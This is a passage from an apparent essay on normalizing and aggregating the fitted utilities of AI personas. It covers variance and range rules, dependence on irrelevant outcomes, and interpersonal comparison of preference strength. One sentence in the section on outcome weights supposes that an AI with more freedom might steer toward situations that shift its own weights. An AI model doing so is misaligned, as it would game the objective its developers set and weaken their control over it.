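The average squared gap over all pairs of outcomes is 2k/(k − 1) times the variance, so giving everyone the same expected gain means giving them the same variance.

The gain has to be measured in some unit, and a utility function has no natural one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the gain to be measured in the same normalized utilities used to make the choice. If we measured it in raw fitted units instead, we would have to divide each persona's utilities by their variance, not their standard deviation. Doubling all of a persona's raw numbers would then halve its influence, which would defeat the purpose of normalizing.

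But the requirement also limits what the argument can show, because variance normalization equalizes expected gains in units that the normalization itself defines. If one person's normalized unit contains ten times as much well-being as another's, equal expected gains in those units give the first person ten times the expected gain in well-being. A developer who doesn't want to make claims about the size of people's gains might prefer to equalize only the chance of success, by using the mean absolute difference. In the six-persona example, both rules choose Y.

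The argument also assumes that c is the same for every pair of outcomes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues derive this from the assumption that relabeling the outcomes would not change any of the probabilities. That is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the panel, but real panels favor some outcomes over others. For example, every persona will prefer a clinic to the asteroid, so a newcomer will never decide the choice between them.

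Yet the asteroid still affects each persona's weight. Suppose two personas have identical utilities for 99 policies, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first gives the asteroid −5 and the second gives it −30. Their standard deviations over all 100 outcomes are 1.11 and 3.15, so after normalization the second persona has only about 35% of the first one's influence on the policies, which are the choices actually available, even though the two have an equal say over an imaginary panel. We could replace the ignorance assumption with the panel's actual preferences, but then each persona's weight would depend on what the others want, as it does in Gonczarowski and Segev's rule.

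### People who care unequally

Equal say is in one way easier to defend for people than for moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues grant that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention a *utility monster*, someone whose preferences are so intense that they would determine almost every social choice, and note that we might think this unfair.

However, the book's case for equal say is limited to theories whose stakes can't be compared. If there is no fact about which of two theories has more at stake, we can't object that equal say ignores the difference. If there is such a fact, MacAskill and colleagues think we should respect it, and they reject variance as a measure of how theories really compare. Two of the book's three authors also wrote the paper that defends variance normalization, so its own supporters place this limit on it. They compare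 a high-stakes theory to Edward Teller's suggestion that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, a disaster nobody would have scaled down so that the hypothesis had no more influence than its rivals.

One of their arguments concerns a man named Meursault, who gradually comes to believe that nothing matters. He gives up on the value of art, then on his duties to other people, and finally on his own happiness. He would naturally be described as seeing less and less value in the world. But under variance normalization, or any other rule that depends only on the pattern of his utilities, the total value he sees stays the same until he gives up on his own happiness, and then drops to zero.

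The same would happen to a persona. Suppose it cares about ten unrelated issues, and each contributes a standard deviation of 1 to its utilities, for a total standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16. If the persona stops caring about nine of the issues, its total falls to 1, and variance normalization makes its remaining preference count for 3.16 times as much as before. That is right if everyone has a fixed amount of influence to divide among the issues they care about, but wrong if influence should reflect how much people care, because the persona cares about the tenth issue as much as it did before.

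In another of their examples, Sophie used to value her family's welfare above that of strangers and now values everyone's equally. She might have come to care less about her family, or more about strangers. Both changes would leave her with the same ranking of outcomes and the same proportions between her utilities, so any rescaling rule treats them the same. Yet the difference is easy to understand, and it would affect how much she had at stake in a decision about strangers.

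A defender of equal say can reply that political equality works like this too. A citizen who cares about one issue gets the same vote as a citizen who cares about ten. This reply is good if a mean-utility target is meant to be a fair procedure, but much weaker if the target is meant to measure how much good an outcome would do.

### A compromise that makes one side worse off

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, raises a different objection. He studies agents with different goals who cannot communicate but might each act on the same compromise, and he requires the compromise to leave everyone better off than having none. He gives a game in which variance normalization fails this test. Player 1 chooses between a₁ and b₁, and player 2 between a₂ and b₂, with these utilities:

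| Choices | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁, b₂ | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| b₁, a₂ | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| b₁, b₂ | −4 | 2 | −2 |

Without a compromise, player 1 chooses a₁ and player 2 chooses a₂, because each does best with that choice whatever the other does. Both then get 0. The two players' utilities have the same variance, so normalizing doesn't change their relative weights. The total is highest, at 2, when player 1 chooses b₁ and player 2 chooses a₂, but player 1 then gets −1.

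The game doesn't give us a reason to prefer another rescaling rule. Player 2's four utilities are player 1's shifted up by 3 and assigned to different outcomes, so every measure of spread is the same for both. Range normalization and raw averaging pick the same outcome. Player 1 also can't gain from any deal in this game, since 0 is already the best player 1 can get.

A stronger example has four outcomes: a status quo worth 0 to each player, a deal worth 1 to each, a transfer worth −1 to player 1 and 4 to player 2, and a disaster worth −10 to player 1 and 0 to player 2. The standard deviations are 4.39 for player 1 and 1.64 for player 2. The deal gets a normalized total of 0.84 and the transfer gets 2.21, so the transfer wins even though the deal benefits both players. The disaster stretches player 1's scale, which shrinks the weight of player 1's loss from the transfer.

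How much this matters depends on whether anyone can refuse the compromise. Treutlein is concerned with agents who will not join a compromise that harms them. A persona can't refuse to be averaged, and majority voting also leaves some people worse off than the status quo. But if a developer wants the people the personas represent to accept the target, every rule that adds up utilities has this problem.

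### Personas with almost no preferences

Variance normalization gives a completely indifferent persona no influence and a very slightly opinionated one full influence. Like the other normalization rules, it also enlarges accidental differences in the fitted utilities of a persona with no preferences.

The program that answers at random, which Mazeika and colleagues used as a baseline, is the extreme case. The utilities fitted to its answers predicted the preferred outcome in held-out pairs 50.3% of the time, no better than a coin toss, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o. These utilities contain no information, but standardizing gives them the same spread as GPT-4o's.

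By a rough calculation, with 20 answers per pair and about 36 comparisons per outcome, sampling error alone would give a random persona's utilities a standard deviation of about 0.05 noise units. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's utilities would be about 2.2. In a raw average, the random persona would therefore have about 2% of the influence of a persona as consistent as GPT-4o. Variance normalization would give the two equal influence.

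If the errors are independent, they can mostly cancel out in a large panel. Suppose 20 personas in a panel of 100 answer at random. After standardizing, their combined contribution to each outcome's average has a standard deviation of √20/100, or about 0.04, which is small unless the leading outcomes are close. But all the personas come from the same language model. If the 20 have no real preferences in character and all lean slightly toward, say, outcomes with more vivid wording, their errors will not cancel. Their combined contribution could then have a standard deviation as high as 0.2, because standardizing would give this shared bias a fifth of the total weight.

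Held-out accuracy can reveal this kind of noise when the errors are random. A developer could drop any persona whose utilities predict no better than chance, but a sharp cutoff would treat personas just above and just below it very differently. A smoother method is to fit each persona's utilities twice, on separate halves of its answers, and multiply its weight by the correlation between the two fits. A random persona would get a weight near zero, and a consistent one would keep almost all of its weight. Neither check would catch a quirk that appears in both halves. To find it, the developer would have to reword the outcomes and see whether the preferences change.

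Neither check would reduce the weight of a persona whose preferences are weak but real. If a persona picks its favorite 55% of the time, that preference can be measured accurately with enough answers, and variance normalization will then give the persona as much weight as any other.

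## How much does the result depend on which outcomes are listed?

A persona's range and standard deviation both depend on the outcome list, so adding or removing an outcome can change the persona's weight. Adding an outcome can change the winner even when no persona wants the new outcome.

In the six-persona example, range normalization chose X, with totals of 3.5 for X, 3 for Y and 2.5 for Z. Adding an outcome W changes the winner to Y, even though no persona prefers W to X. W is worth −2 to B1 and B2, 1 to each of the three O personas and 0 to D. The B personas' utilities now run from −2 to 2 instead of from 0 to 2, so each one's preference for X over Y counts for 0.5 instead of 1. The totals become 3.5 for X, 4 for Y and 3.5 for Z.

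Variance normalization has the same weakness. It selects Y from the original list, but X if we add V instead of W. V is worth 1 to the B personas, −1 to the O personas and 0 to D, and again no persona prefers the new outcome to X. Adding V raises the O personas' standard deviation from 0.58 to 0.88 and lowers the B personas' from 1 to 0.93. As a result, the O personas' combined preference for Y over X shrinks from 5.2 to 3.4, while the B personas' preference for X over Y grows from 4 to 4.3.

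Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, found this effect in AI agents that act on a variance-normalized mixture of moral theories. In one test, a trolley problem, the agent can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it harms fewer people, and it does. In the "doomsday" version, the agent can also cause a catastrophe. None of the theories would choose the catastrophe, but with that option added, the agent no longer switches the trolley. We would expect this if the catastrophe stretches the utilitarian scale more than the scale of a theory that forbids causing harm.

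A commenter on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* warns that whoever writes the list could rig the weights by adding impossible outcomes that one side finds extremely good or bad and the other hardly cares about. The side with strong feelings about them would then lose influence over everything else.

### Armstrong's result

A rule for choosing from a list satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives* if deleting outcomes it did not choose never changes its choice. This condition is closely related to Arrow's condition of the same name. In *No independence of irrelevant alternatives picture proof*, Armstrong shows that no rule can satisfy it while treating people alike, always choosing an *efficient* outcome (one on the Pareto frontier) and having no outside information about the scales.

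Suppose two people have these utilities for five outcomes:

(0, 3), (1.2, 2.6), (2, 2), (2.6, 1.2), (3, 0)

Swapping the two people gives the same five pairs, so a rule that treats them alike must choose the middle outcome, (2, 2). Now delete the last two outcomes. By independence, the rule must still choose (2, 2). But we can halve the first person's utilities and subtract 2 from the second's without changing anyone's preferences. The three remaining outcomes become

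(0, 1), (0.6, 0.6), (1, 0)

and this list is symmetric too. The rule must therefore choose its middle outcome, which is the original (1.2, 2.6), and that contradicts the previous step. Range and variance normalization both make this switch.

One commenter objects that the deleted outcomes were relevant because they were the first person's favorites and could serve as bargaining chips, so removing them gives the second person more power. Armstrong replies that independence assumes there are no such chips, and that his proof could be restated as a proof that every symmetric bargaining solution has them.

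The other outcomes on the list can matter even though personas don't bargain. Dhillon and Mertens argue that evidence of how strongly someone prefers x to y must come from comparing both with other alternatives, so a rule that measures intensity from preferences alone has to use the rest of the list.

Each way of avoiding Armstrong's conclusion gives something up. Raw averaging in noise units satisfies independence because its scale comes from how consistent the answers are. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) keeps Arrow's version of independence by limiting which preferences people may have, and it does not require preferences to be transitive.

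### Catastrophes and kayaks

The sample outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' appendix include a kayak, $10, a job as a fry cook at McDonald's and the asteroid impact. Suppose a persona's utilities for the ordinary outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and range from −2.5 to 2.5. The table shows how much of the persona's weight on ordinary outcomes remains when the list also includes the asteroid impact.

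| Utility of the asteroid | Range | Variance, 100 outcomes | Variance, 500 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 67% | 90% | 98% |
| −10 | 40% | 71% | 91% |
| −30 | 15% | 32% | 60% |

Under variance normalization, the catastrophe affects the scale less when the list is longer, because one outcome at a distance c from the mean adds only about c²/k to the variance of k outcomes. Under range normalization, a longer list doesn't reduce the catastrophe's effect in this way.

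Under range normalization, a persona that puts the asteroid at −30 has less than a quarter as much influence on everyday policies as one that puts it at −5. This difference can change which policy wins, which wouldn't happen if every persona's weight fell by the same proportion.

Including a catastrophe in the list of outcomes makes it easier to defend giving every persona the same utility range, but the policies then all fall within a tiny part of that range, so the fitted utilities have to be very precise.

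The ordinary outcomes on the list also affect the weights. Seven of the twenty sample outcomes are things the chooser receives, from $10 to a furnished apartment in New York. A persona that cares a lot about possessions will have widely spread utilities on such a list, so normalizing will give it less weight on policy questions. Normalizing the simulated politicians' utilities over a general list like this one, instead of over policy proposals alone, could give the politicians quite different weights.

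### Duplicates

Listing Z twice doesn't change any persona's best or worst outcome, so it has no effect on range normalization, but it does affect variance normalization. The O personas find Z middling, so a second copy lowers their standard deviation from 0.58 to 0.53 and raises their weight by 8%. D's standard deviation rises from 2.98 to 3.61, which lowers D's weight by about a sixth. Repeating the one outcome D cares about therefore makes that outcome less likely to win. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong finds that range normalization is the only one of the five rules he compares that is unaffected by duplicates.

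He is more worried about a subtler kind of duplication. Suppose a list contains every combination of two decisions, whether to build a clinic and whether to build a road. One persona cares only about the clinic and another only about the road, so each has utilities of 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Now let the clinic plan also depend on whether the proposal is in blue or black ink, which nobody cares about and which are equally likely. The clinic plans are now "always build," "build if blue," "build if black" and "never build," worth 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to the first persona. That persona's standard deviation falls to 0.35, which raises its weight by 41% relative to the other persona's, even though both personas' utilities still range from 0 to 1.

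Near-copies are harder to find and delete than exact copies, especially if a language model wrote the list. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that near-copies also distort the standard method of fitting one set of scores to many people's pooled comparisons. They had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Romance got the highest average score with the original descriptions, but art did after they added near-copies of some descriptions. Pooling votes instead of using individual utilities therefore doesn't protect against a badly balanced list.

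Their remedy is to weight each text by the share of all possible texts that are closer to it than to any other text on the list. They measure closeness between *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning. In a two-dimensional illustration, three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a point very close to the third corner leaves that corner with 0.025 and gives the new point 0.395, so together they weigh only slightly more than the corner did alone. With these weights, the scores for food, art and romance stayed about the same when the near-copies were added.

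The same idea would work for variance normalization. If each copy of Z counted half, every standard deviation would return to its original value. But the method assumes that texts with similar embeddings have similar value to people. "You receive $10" and "You receive $500,000" differ by a few characters, so a developer would need to check that their embeddings are far enough apart.

### One decision or all decisions

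So far we have assumed a fixed list of outcomes, but an AI trained on the result will face many decisions, each with only a few options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish *narrow* normalization, which rescales utilities over the options in the current decision, from *broad* normalization, which rescales them once over all the decisions that might arise. They prefer broad normalization for two reasons.

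The first is that every narrow rule can produce cycles. Suppose ten personas have these utilities:

| Personas | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Three | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two outcomes are available, every normalization rule reduces to a majority vote. B then beats A by seven to three, C beats B by seven to three, and A beats C by six to four. An AI that renormalized for each decision would therefore have circular preferences. If it normalized once over all three outcomes, everyone would have a range of 2 and the totals would be 4.5 for A, 5 for B and 5.5 for C, so the AI would consistently prefer C to B and B to A.

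The second reason, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider more important, is that a decision can matter more to one side than to another. Narrow range normalization gives a persona's preferences the same weight when the decision is about the color of a bus as when it is about the persona's own deportation.

Narrow normalization, which rescales each decision separately, can leave everyone worse off. Suppose one persona prefers a bridge to a tunnel by 10 and a park to a pool by 1, while another prefers the tunnel by 1 and the pool by 10. Narrow normalization sets all four gaps to 1, so both decisions are tied. If a coin flip settles each tie, each persona gains 5.5 on average, compared with getting its less preferred option both times. Broad normalization gives the personas equal weight across both decisions and chooses the bridge and the pool, so each gains 10.

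The commenter who warned about impossible outcomes mentions a related argument against excluding them. A plan made before anyone knows which outcomes are possible is efficient only if the weights it gives people's preferences don't depend on which outcomes turn out to be achievable. This is a good reason to set the weights in advance, but it doesn't determine what they should be.

The main drawback of broad normalization is that it is harder to apply, because we need to know how an option compares with everything else that might come up. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want a standard of correct choice rather than a practical procedure. For a developer, the outcome list must represent the decisions the AI will face, and a collection of convenient survey questions may not do that.

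### How much each outcome should count

Broad normalization also needs a *measure*, which assigns a weight p(x) to each outcome, with the weights adding up to 1. Persona i's mean and variance are then

m_i = Σ p(x) u_i(x) and Σ p(x) [u_i(x) − m_i]²

Weighting all k outcomes equally sets every p(x) to 1/k. With 100 outcomes weighted this way, the persona that rates the asteroid at −30 keeps 32% of its influence over ordinary outcomes. If the asteroid's weight is 1 in 10,000 instead, the persona keeps 96%.

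Range normalization ignores these weights, so any outcome with a positive probability counts in full. A developer using it has fewer numbers to choose but must decide exactly which outcomes to list. The range also tends to grow as the list gets longer. If a persona's utilities are normally distributed, their range averages about 5 standard deviations with 100 outcomes and 6.1 with 500. For a second persona that divides everything into good and bad, the range stays the same. Going from 100 to 500 outcomes of the same kind would therefore reduce the first persona's weight by almost a fifth relative to the second's. The standard deviation doesn't tend to grow with the list, which supports another commenter's point that variance is easier to estimate from a sample.

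Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the measure from the decision-maker's *fundamental prior*, the probabilities that person would assign before seeing any evidence. They don't use current beliefs because the weights would then shift whenever the person learned something. People have different priors, so a panel would need a common one. They reply that combining people's preferences consistently requires an agreed set of probabilities anyway. Even if they are right, someone would have to choose the common prior, and that choice would affect how much influence each persona has.

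A developer might prefer to count how often the AI meets each kind of decision. Ecoffet and Lehman do something similar by averaging each theory's variance over the situations their agent encounters. But the weights influence the agent's actions, which affect the situations it encounters and therefore the weights. The variances stabilized in their experiments, but an AI with more freedom might steer toward situations that change the weights greatly, so it would be safer to decide how much each kind of situation counts before training.

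### Using only efficient outcomes

R, S and T lose under every rule in the six-persona example, yet X's win under range normalization depends on their being listed. Deleting R makes X and Y tie, and deleting both R and S makes Y win. Arrow called range normalization "extremely unsatisfactory" because its result can depend on outcomes that are worse for some people and better for nobody.

Gonczarowski and Segev's rule avoids the problem by taking each persona's best and worst only from the efficient outcomes and lotteries. The score of an outcome x is

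V(x) = (1/n) · Σ [u_i(x) − min u_i] / [max u_i − min u_i]

with each minimum and maximum taken over that efficient set. Y wins the six-persona example under this rule, as before. With the minimums subtracted, the totals for X, Y and Z are 2, 3 and 1 before dividing by the number of personas. Adding W changes nothing because X is better for the B personas and equally good for everyone else. V has no effect either, for a similar reason.

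Gonczarowski and Segev prove that, apart from the choice of unit, this is the only measure of how far each outcome falls short of the best one that satisfies six axioms. One axiom, a weaker form of independence, requires that deleting outcomes not change the difference in score between any two that remain, as long as each person's best outcome and worst efficient outcome are as good for that person as before.

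The condition is necessary because an efficient outcome can change the winner without winning. Suppose we add Q, worth 2 to each B persona, −1 to each O persona and 1 to D. Q is efficient because no other outcome gives both B personas 2 and D more than 0. Adding Q widens each O persona's range on the efficient set from 1 to 3. The totals become 4 for X, 3 for Y, 3 for Z and about 2.1 for Q, so X wins instead of Y.

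The rule also gives less protection as the panel grows, because a single persona can make an outcome efficient. If one persona were evil and ranked the asteroid above everything else, the asteroid would be efficient because every other outcome would be worse for that persona. It would then set the bottom of the scale for every persona that hates it. Before using this rule, a developer should recompute the result without each persona in turn, and also without each outcome in turn, neither of which requires asking the personas more questions.

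## Can strengths of preference be compared between people at all?

Range and variance normalization each use a formula to set one person's utility scale relative to another's, and the result can change when someone adds an outcome that nobody wants. How bad this is depends on whether there is a fact about how strongly one person cares compared with another. If there is, a formula that gives equal weight to two people who care unequally is mistaken. If there isn't, neither formula can be more accurate than the other, and choosing between them requires some other reason.

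### The skeptical argument

Robbins (1932) attacked a popular argument for redistribution, which held that people value an extra pound less the more income they have, so moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one should increase total satisfaction. He accepted that each person values extra income less as their income grows, but denied that this lets us compare one person's satisfaction with another's. We can check whether A prefers a loaf of bread to some other use of sixpence by asking A or watching what A buys. But asking A and B won't tell us whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, because each may claim to be more satisfied. Robbins added that blood tests wouldn't measure their satisfaction either.

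The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A utility function represents a person's choices, or the preferences behind them, and nothing else.
2. Choices, even choices among lotteries, leave each person's utilities with an arbitrary shift and scale.
3. No further fact makes one person's unit larger than, smaller than or equal to another's.
4. So there is no fact about whether one person's preference is stronger than another's.

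The second premise is a mathematical result and hard to dispute, but the third doesn't follow from it. Thermometers in two rooms can use different and equally arbitrary units, and there is still a fact about which room is hotter. A skeptic has to explain why preferences are not like temperatures in this respect.

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, separates two claims that skeptics often conflate. A comparison is *underdetermined* if the evidence is consistent with it but doesn't imply it. It is *indeterminate* if, in addition, no independent fact settles it. List quotes the economist William Stanley Jevons, who thought one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another. If it were more sensitive to everything in the same proportion, nobody could tell. This is a good argument for underdetermination, but it establishes indeterminacy only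 if there are no facts beyond what evidence could reveal.

Robbins mostly argued for the weaker claim that observation and introspection could never show whether assumptions about other people's satisfactions "are true or false." Arrow went further in his 1951 book and wrote that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning."

Robbins also explained how people compare satisfactions in daily life. He thought people in Western democracies agree to assume for tax purposes that everyone has the same capacity for satisfaction. If a visitor from another civilization insisted that his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as a lower caste, Robbins thought we could call this hateful but could not prove it false. He considered our own assumption of equality no more scientific, though it might still be convenient or morally right.

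### Which rules need which comparisons

Some social choice rules need no comparison of preference strength between people, and others need only certain kinds. Sen developed a framework for telling these rules apart, which List sets out in detail. The framework identifies which changes to the utility numbers would preserve all the real information. A comparison is meaningful only if it still holds after every such change.

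A *level comparison* concerns who is better off, and a *unit comparison* concerns who gains or loses more. To see which of these a sum requires, suppose a town must choose between a park and a road, and that two residents have these utilities:

| | Park | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 4 |
| Ben | 9 | 4 |

The park has the higher total, 9 to 8. A rule that favors the worst-off resident would choose the road, because the lowest utility is 4 with the road and 0 with the park.

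Adding 10 to both of Ada's utilities makes her levels no longer comparable with Ben's but doesn't change her gains and losses. The park still has the higher total, 19 to 18. But Ben is now worse off than Ada under either plan, so the worst-off rule switches to the park.

If we instead take the square root of all four original numbers, the order of everyone's levels stays the same, but the relative sizes of the gaps change. The worst-off rule still selects the road, since the lowest utility is now 2 for the road and 0 for the park. The totals become 3 for the park and 4 for the road, so the sum switches from the park to the road.

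Ranking outcomes by the sum of people's utilities therefore requires comparable units but not comparable levels. We need to know whether Ben's loss from the road is larger than Ada's gain, but not which of them has the better life. The table gives a rule for each kind of information.

| What we can compare between people | Changes that preserve it | A rule that can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither levels nor units | A separate shift and scale for each person | Majority vote |
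| Who is above or below a shared zero | Separate increasing transformations that keep zero fixed | Fewest people below zero |
| Levels | The same increasing transformation for everyone | Help the worst-off |
| Units | A separate shift for each person but a shared scale | Highest total |
| Levels and units | A shared shift and a shared scale | A total that gives lower-ranked people more weight |

List reports that some rule can meet all the conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem if we can compare people's utility levels, units or positions relative to a shared zero, but that no rule can if we can't compare any of these. Learning how each person ranks lotteries doesn't help, because it doesn't let us make any of these comparisons, so we are still in the first row. Range and variance normalization also use only the information in that row, so they have to violate independence of irrelevant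 alternatives.

### Everyday judgments

The most direct reply to the skeptic is that people make these comparisons all the time and some of them are obviously correct. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives the example of Donald, who donates $5 so that a child in a malarial region gets a mosquito net. Donald loses far less than the child can expect to gain, and Greaves and Lederman think any theory of well-being that denies this is false.

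Such judgments can vary between times and places without being conventions, though Robbins would say the variation suggests that they are. People in different times and places have also disagreed about the causes of disease, even though those causes were matters of fact. In Donald's case, there is hardly any disagreement to explain.

Everyday judgments about whose preference is stronger are reliable mainly when the difference is enormous. Nobody has a clear intuition about whether one person's preference for a stadium is 1.2 times as strong as another's for a clinic, and when the averages are close, the result can depend on that ratio. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) proposes a model in which we can rank some pairs of people's states and not others. This seems about right as a description of what people know. If so, everyday judgment can rule out some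 absurd weights but not identify a single correct set.

### Adding an assumption

List agrees that people's choices don't settle how their strengths of preference compare, but denies that this makes comparison impossible. He borrows an argument about translation from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist notices that speakers of an unfamiliar language agree with "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit is in view. The word might mean "rabbit." With suitable changes elsewhere in the dictionary, it might also mean "undetached rabbit part," and nothing the speakers do would rule this out. Translators choose the simpler dictionary and continue translating.

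Comparing utilities takes a similar extra assumption. One option is to assume a fixed link between utility and something observable, such as facial expressions, brain activity or how readily a person makes a choice. Let g_i(x, y) be person i's observable response to getting x instead of y. The assumption is

g_i(x, y) = ψ(u_i(x) − u_i(y))

where ψ is an increasing function that is the same for everybody. If we multiplied one person's utilities by ten, that person would need a different ψ to produce the same responses, and the assumption forbids this. So everyone must have the same unit.

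Raw averaging in noise units relies on an assumption of this form, where the observable response is how often someone picks x over y and ψ is the normal cumulative distribution function Φ. Counting just-noticeable differences relies on the same assumption.

Harsanyi defended the fixed link as good scientific method. He thought that if two people have similar preferences and react the same way to everything, a hidden difference in their utilities would be a "completely gratuitous hypothesis." A skeptic can answer that we have no scientific reason to assume anything about hidden utilities, including that they are equal.

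Harsanyi's principle is convincing for people who react alike, but less helpful for people who don't. Suppose two workers lose the same job, and one is visibly upset while the other shrugs. If we assumed a fixed link between expression and utility, we would give the second worker's loss less weight. Many of us would suspect that this worker is merely reserved, but to correct for temperament we need another sign of how much people care and a reason to trust it more than their visible reactions.

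List's other option works even if we have nothing but choices among lotteries. We pick two states, such as severe deprivation and having everything one needs, and stipulate that moving from the bad one to the good one is an equal gain for everybody:

u_1(good) − u_1(bad) = u_2(good) − u_2(bad) = … = u_n(good) − u_n(bad)

List allows each person to have their own pair of states. A diabetic and an athlete, for example, may need different things.

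Range normalization is a special case in which each person's pair consists of their worst and best outcomes among those being ranked. List's stipulation is plausible because of what deprivation and sufficiency are, but an outcome isn't a deprivation just because it ranks last. His argument therefore supports range normalization only when each person's worst outcome is a state of deprivation and their best is a state of sufficiency.

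### Preferring to be someone else

Harsanyi also looked for comparisons between people's strengths of preference in what philosophers call *extended preferences*. Greaves and Lederman illustrate these with two people in a restaurant, Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Each might also have a preference between eating meat as Makena, with her tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his.

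A single judge with extended preferences can supply a common unit. Write v(x, i) for the judge's utility for being person i and eating x. Because one judge ranks all the combinations, and lotteries over them, v has only one shift and one scale. Suppose the judge is indifferent between two gambles. In one, the judge has an even chance of being Makena or Laurence, and will eat meat either way. In the other, the judge has the same chances but will eat fish. Then

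v(meat, Makena) + v(meat, Laurence) = v(fish, Makena) + v(fish, Laurence)

and rearranging gives

v(meat, Makena) − v(fish, Makena) = v(fish, Laurence) − v(meat, Laurence)

Makena therefore gains exactly as much from getting her favorite as Laurence does from getting his.

Makena can sensibly prefer being Laurence, even though she can't be Laurence. Greaves and Lederman compare this with a deluded man's belief that he is the philosopher David Hume. His belief is about his own place in the world, and we understand it even though it couldn't be true. People can also prefer things they know won't happen, as when someone with an incurable illness would prefer to be healthy.

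A harder problem is that judges may disagree. Harsanyi argued that they would agree if we described the lives fully enough. People's tastes have causes, such as genes and upbringing. If one judge prefers a life of adventure and another a quiet life, we should add to the description of each life the causes that would make someone enjoy it. He thought both judges would then rank the two lives the same way.

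Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, rejects this argument because it confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In his example, Olga values understanding more than money, and Neil values money more than understanding. Even if we describe a banker's life as including a banker's upbringing and love of money, Olga doesn't want that life, because her own upbringing still shapes how she judges it.

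If judges disagree, someone has to combine their extended preferences, and *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016) shows that this runs into a problem related to Arrow's theorem. Averaging the judges' utilities would also require a common scale, which raises the original question again. Using a single judge, perhaps a language model, would avoid both problems, but a different judge could give a different scale.

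### A cycle, and three ways out

Greaves and Lederman's main objection applies even if someone finds a good way to combine the judges. It concerns the view that a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the person's own preferences. Such a theory should respect what people prefer for their own lives, and presumably also any extended preference that everyone shares.

These two requirements can conflict. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer policy w to policy z for their own lives. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Olga under z than Neil under w, and would rather be Neil under z than Olga under w. Writing ">" for "is better off than," we get

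Olga under w > Olga under z > Neil under w > Neil under z > Olga under w

which is a cycle. Olga's and Neil's preferences about their own lives supply two of the steps, and unanimous agreement supplies the other two.

The cycle is possible only if a rational judge can reject other people's preferences about their own lives. Olga might do this because she thinks so little of a banker's values that, if she had to have them, she would want an academic job that frustrated them. Her view seems neither irrational nor uninformed.

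A defender of extended preferences could let the theory override what people want for their own lives, but would then give up the idea that well-being consists in satisfying those wants.

Another option is to count one life as at least as good as a second only if no informed judge strictly prefers the second. With millions of judges, almost no two lives would be comparable. If just one informed judge thought education made life worse, a life with more of it would be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to an otherwise identical life with less.

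It would be circular to claim, as a last defense of the theory, that fully rational judges would all agree because they would know which lives are better and prefer them. The theory was supposed to explain "better" by what rational judges prefer. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and defining rational people as those who believe the truths of mathematics.

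Their argument is strong against basing a theory of well-being on extended preferences. It is weaker against a more modest use of them, in which a judge who already thinks there are facts about well-being estimates those facts by imagining other people's lives.

### Why Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle the weights

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem derives a weighted sum of people's utilities from expected utility theory and the Pareto principle, but it doesn't remove the problem of comparing those utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, distinguishes two objections to reading the theorem as a proof of utilitarianism. Sen and the economist John Weymark pressed the first, that the theorem's utilities represent rankings of lotteries and may not measure well-being. For example, someone's utilities for three outcomes could be 0, 1 and 4 while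 their well-being is 0, 1 and 2. Greaves thinks this dispute is mostly about words, because "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory offered one. But she accepts the second objection, that the theorem supports at most a weighted sum. Harsanyi could write society's utility as a plain sum only by choosing each person's scale to fit. For example, 3u_1 + u_2 becomes a plain sum if we record the first person's utilities in a unit a third as large.

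### Comparing something other than choices

We can also reject the skeptic's first premise. Hedonists, who think well-being consists of pleasant experiences, can compare two people by how similar their brain states are. Others think well-being consists of goods such as friendship, knowledge and freedom, and can compare how much of each good two people have. Like Hausman, Broome thinks we should look beyond preferences. Comparisons would be impossible if preferences were our only source of information about well-being, and he takes this to refute the view that they are.

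Robbins's remark about blood applies to brain scans too, because we still have to assume that similar brain states feel similar. That assumption is fairly safe for two healthy human brains, and much safer than assuming that similar choices reflect similar feelings. The main drawback of these views is that they no longer measure preference intensity. Someone may care passionately about preserving a forest they will never visit, but if its survival would make no difference to their experiences, a hedonist gives this preference no weight.

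Greaves and Lederman suggest two alternatives for people who want to keep preferences central. One compares people by the structure of their preferences, for example by treating everyone's third-worst outcome as equally good for them. Range and variance normalization also take this approach.

Another response to the skeptic is that some desires are simply stronger than others, and that this is a basic fact about minds. We say, for example, that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes a parallel proposal about moral theories, using an analogy with electric charge. The coulomb is an arbitrary unit, but one object can still have more charge than another. This response answers the skeptic's third premise, and it would mean that some weights are correct. But physicists can measure charge, and nobody has a comparable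 instrument for desire, so we still wouldn't know which weights those are.

### What a normalization can claim to be

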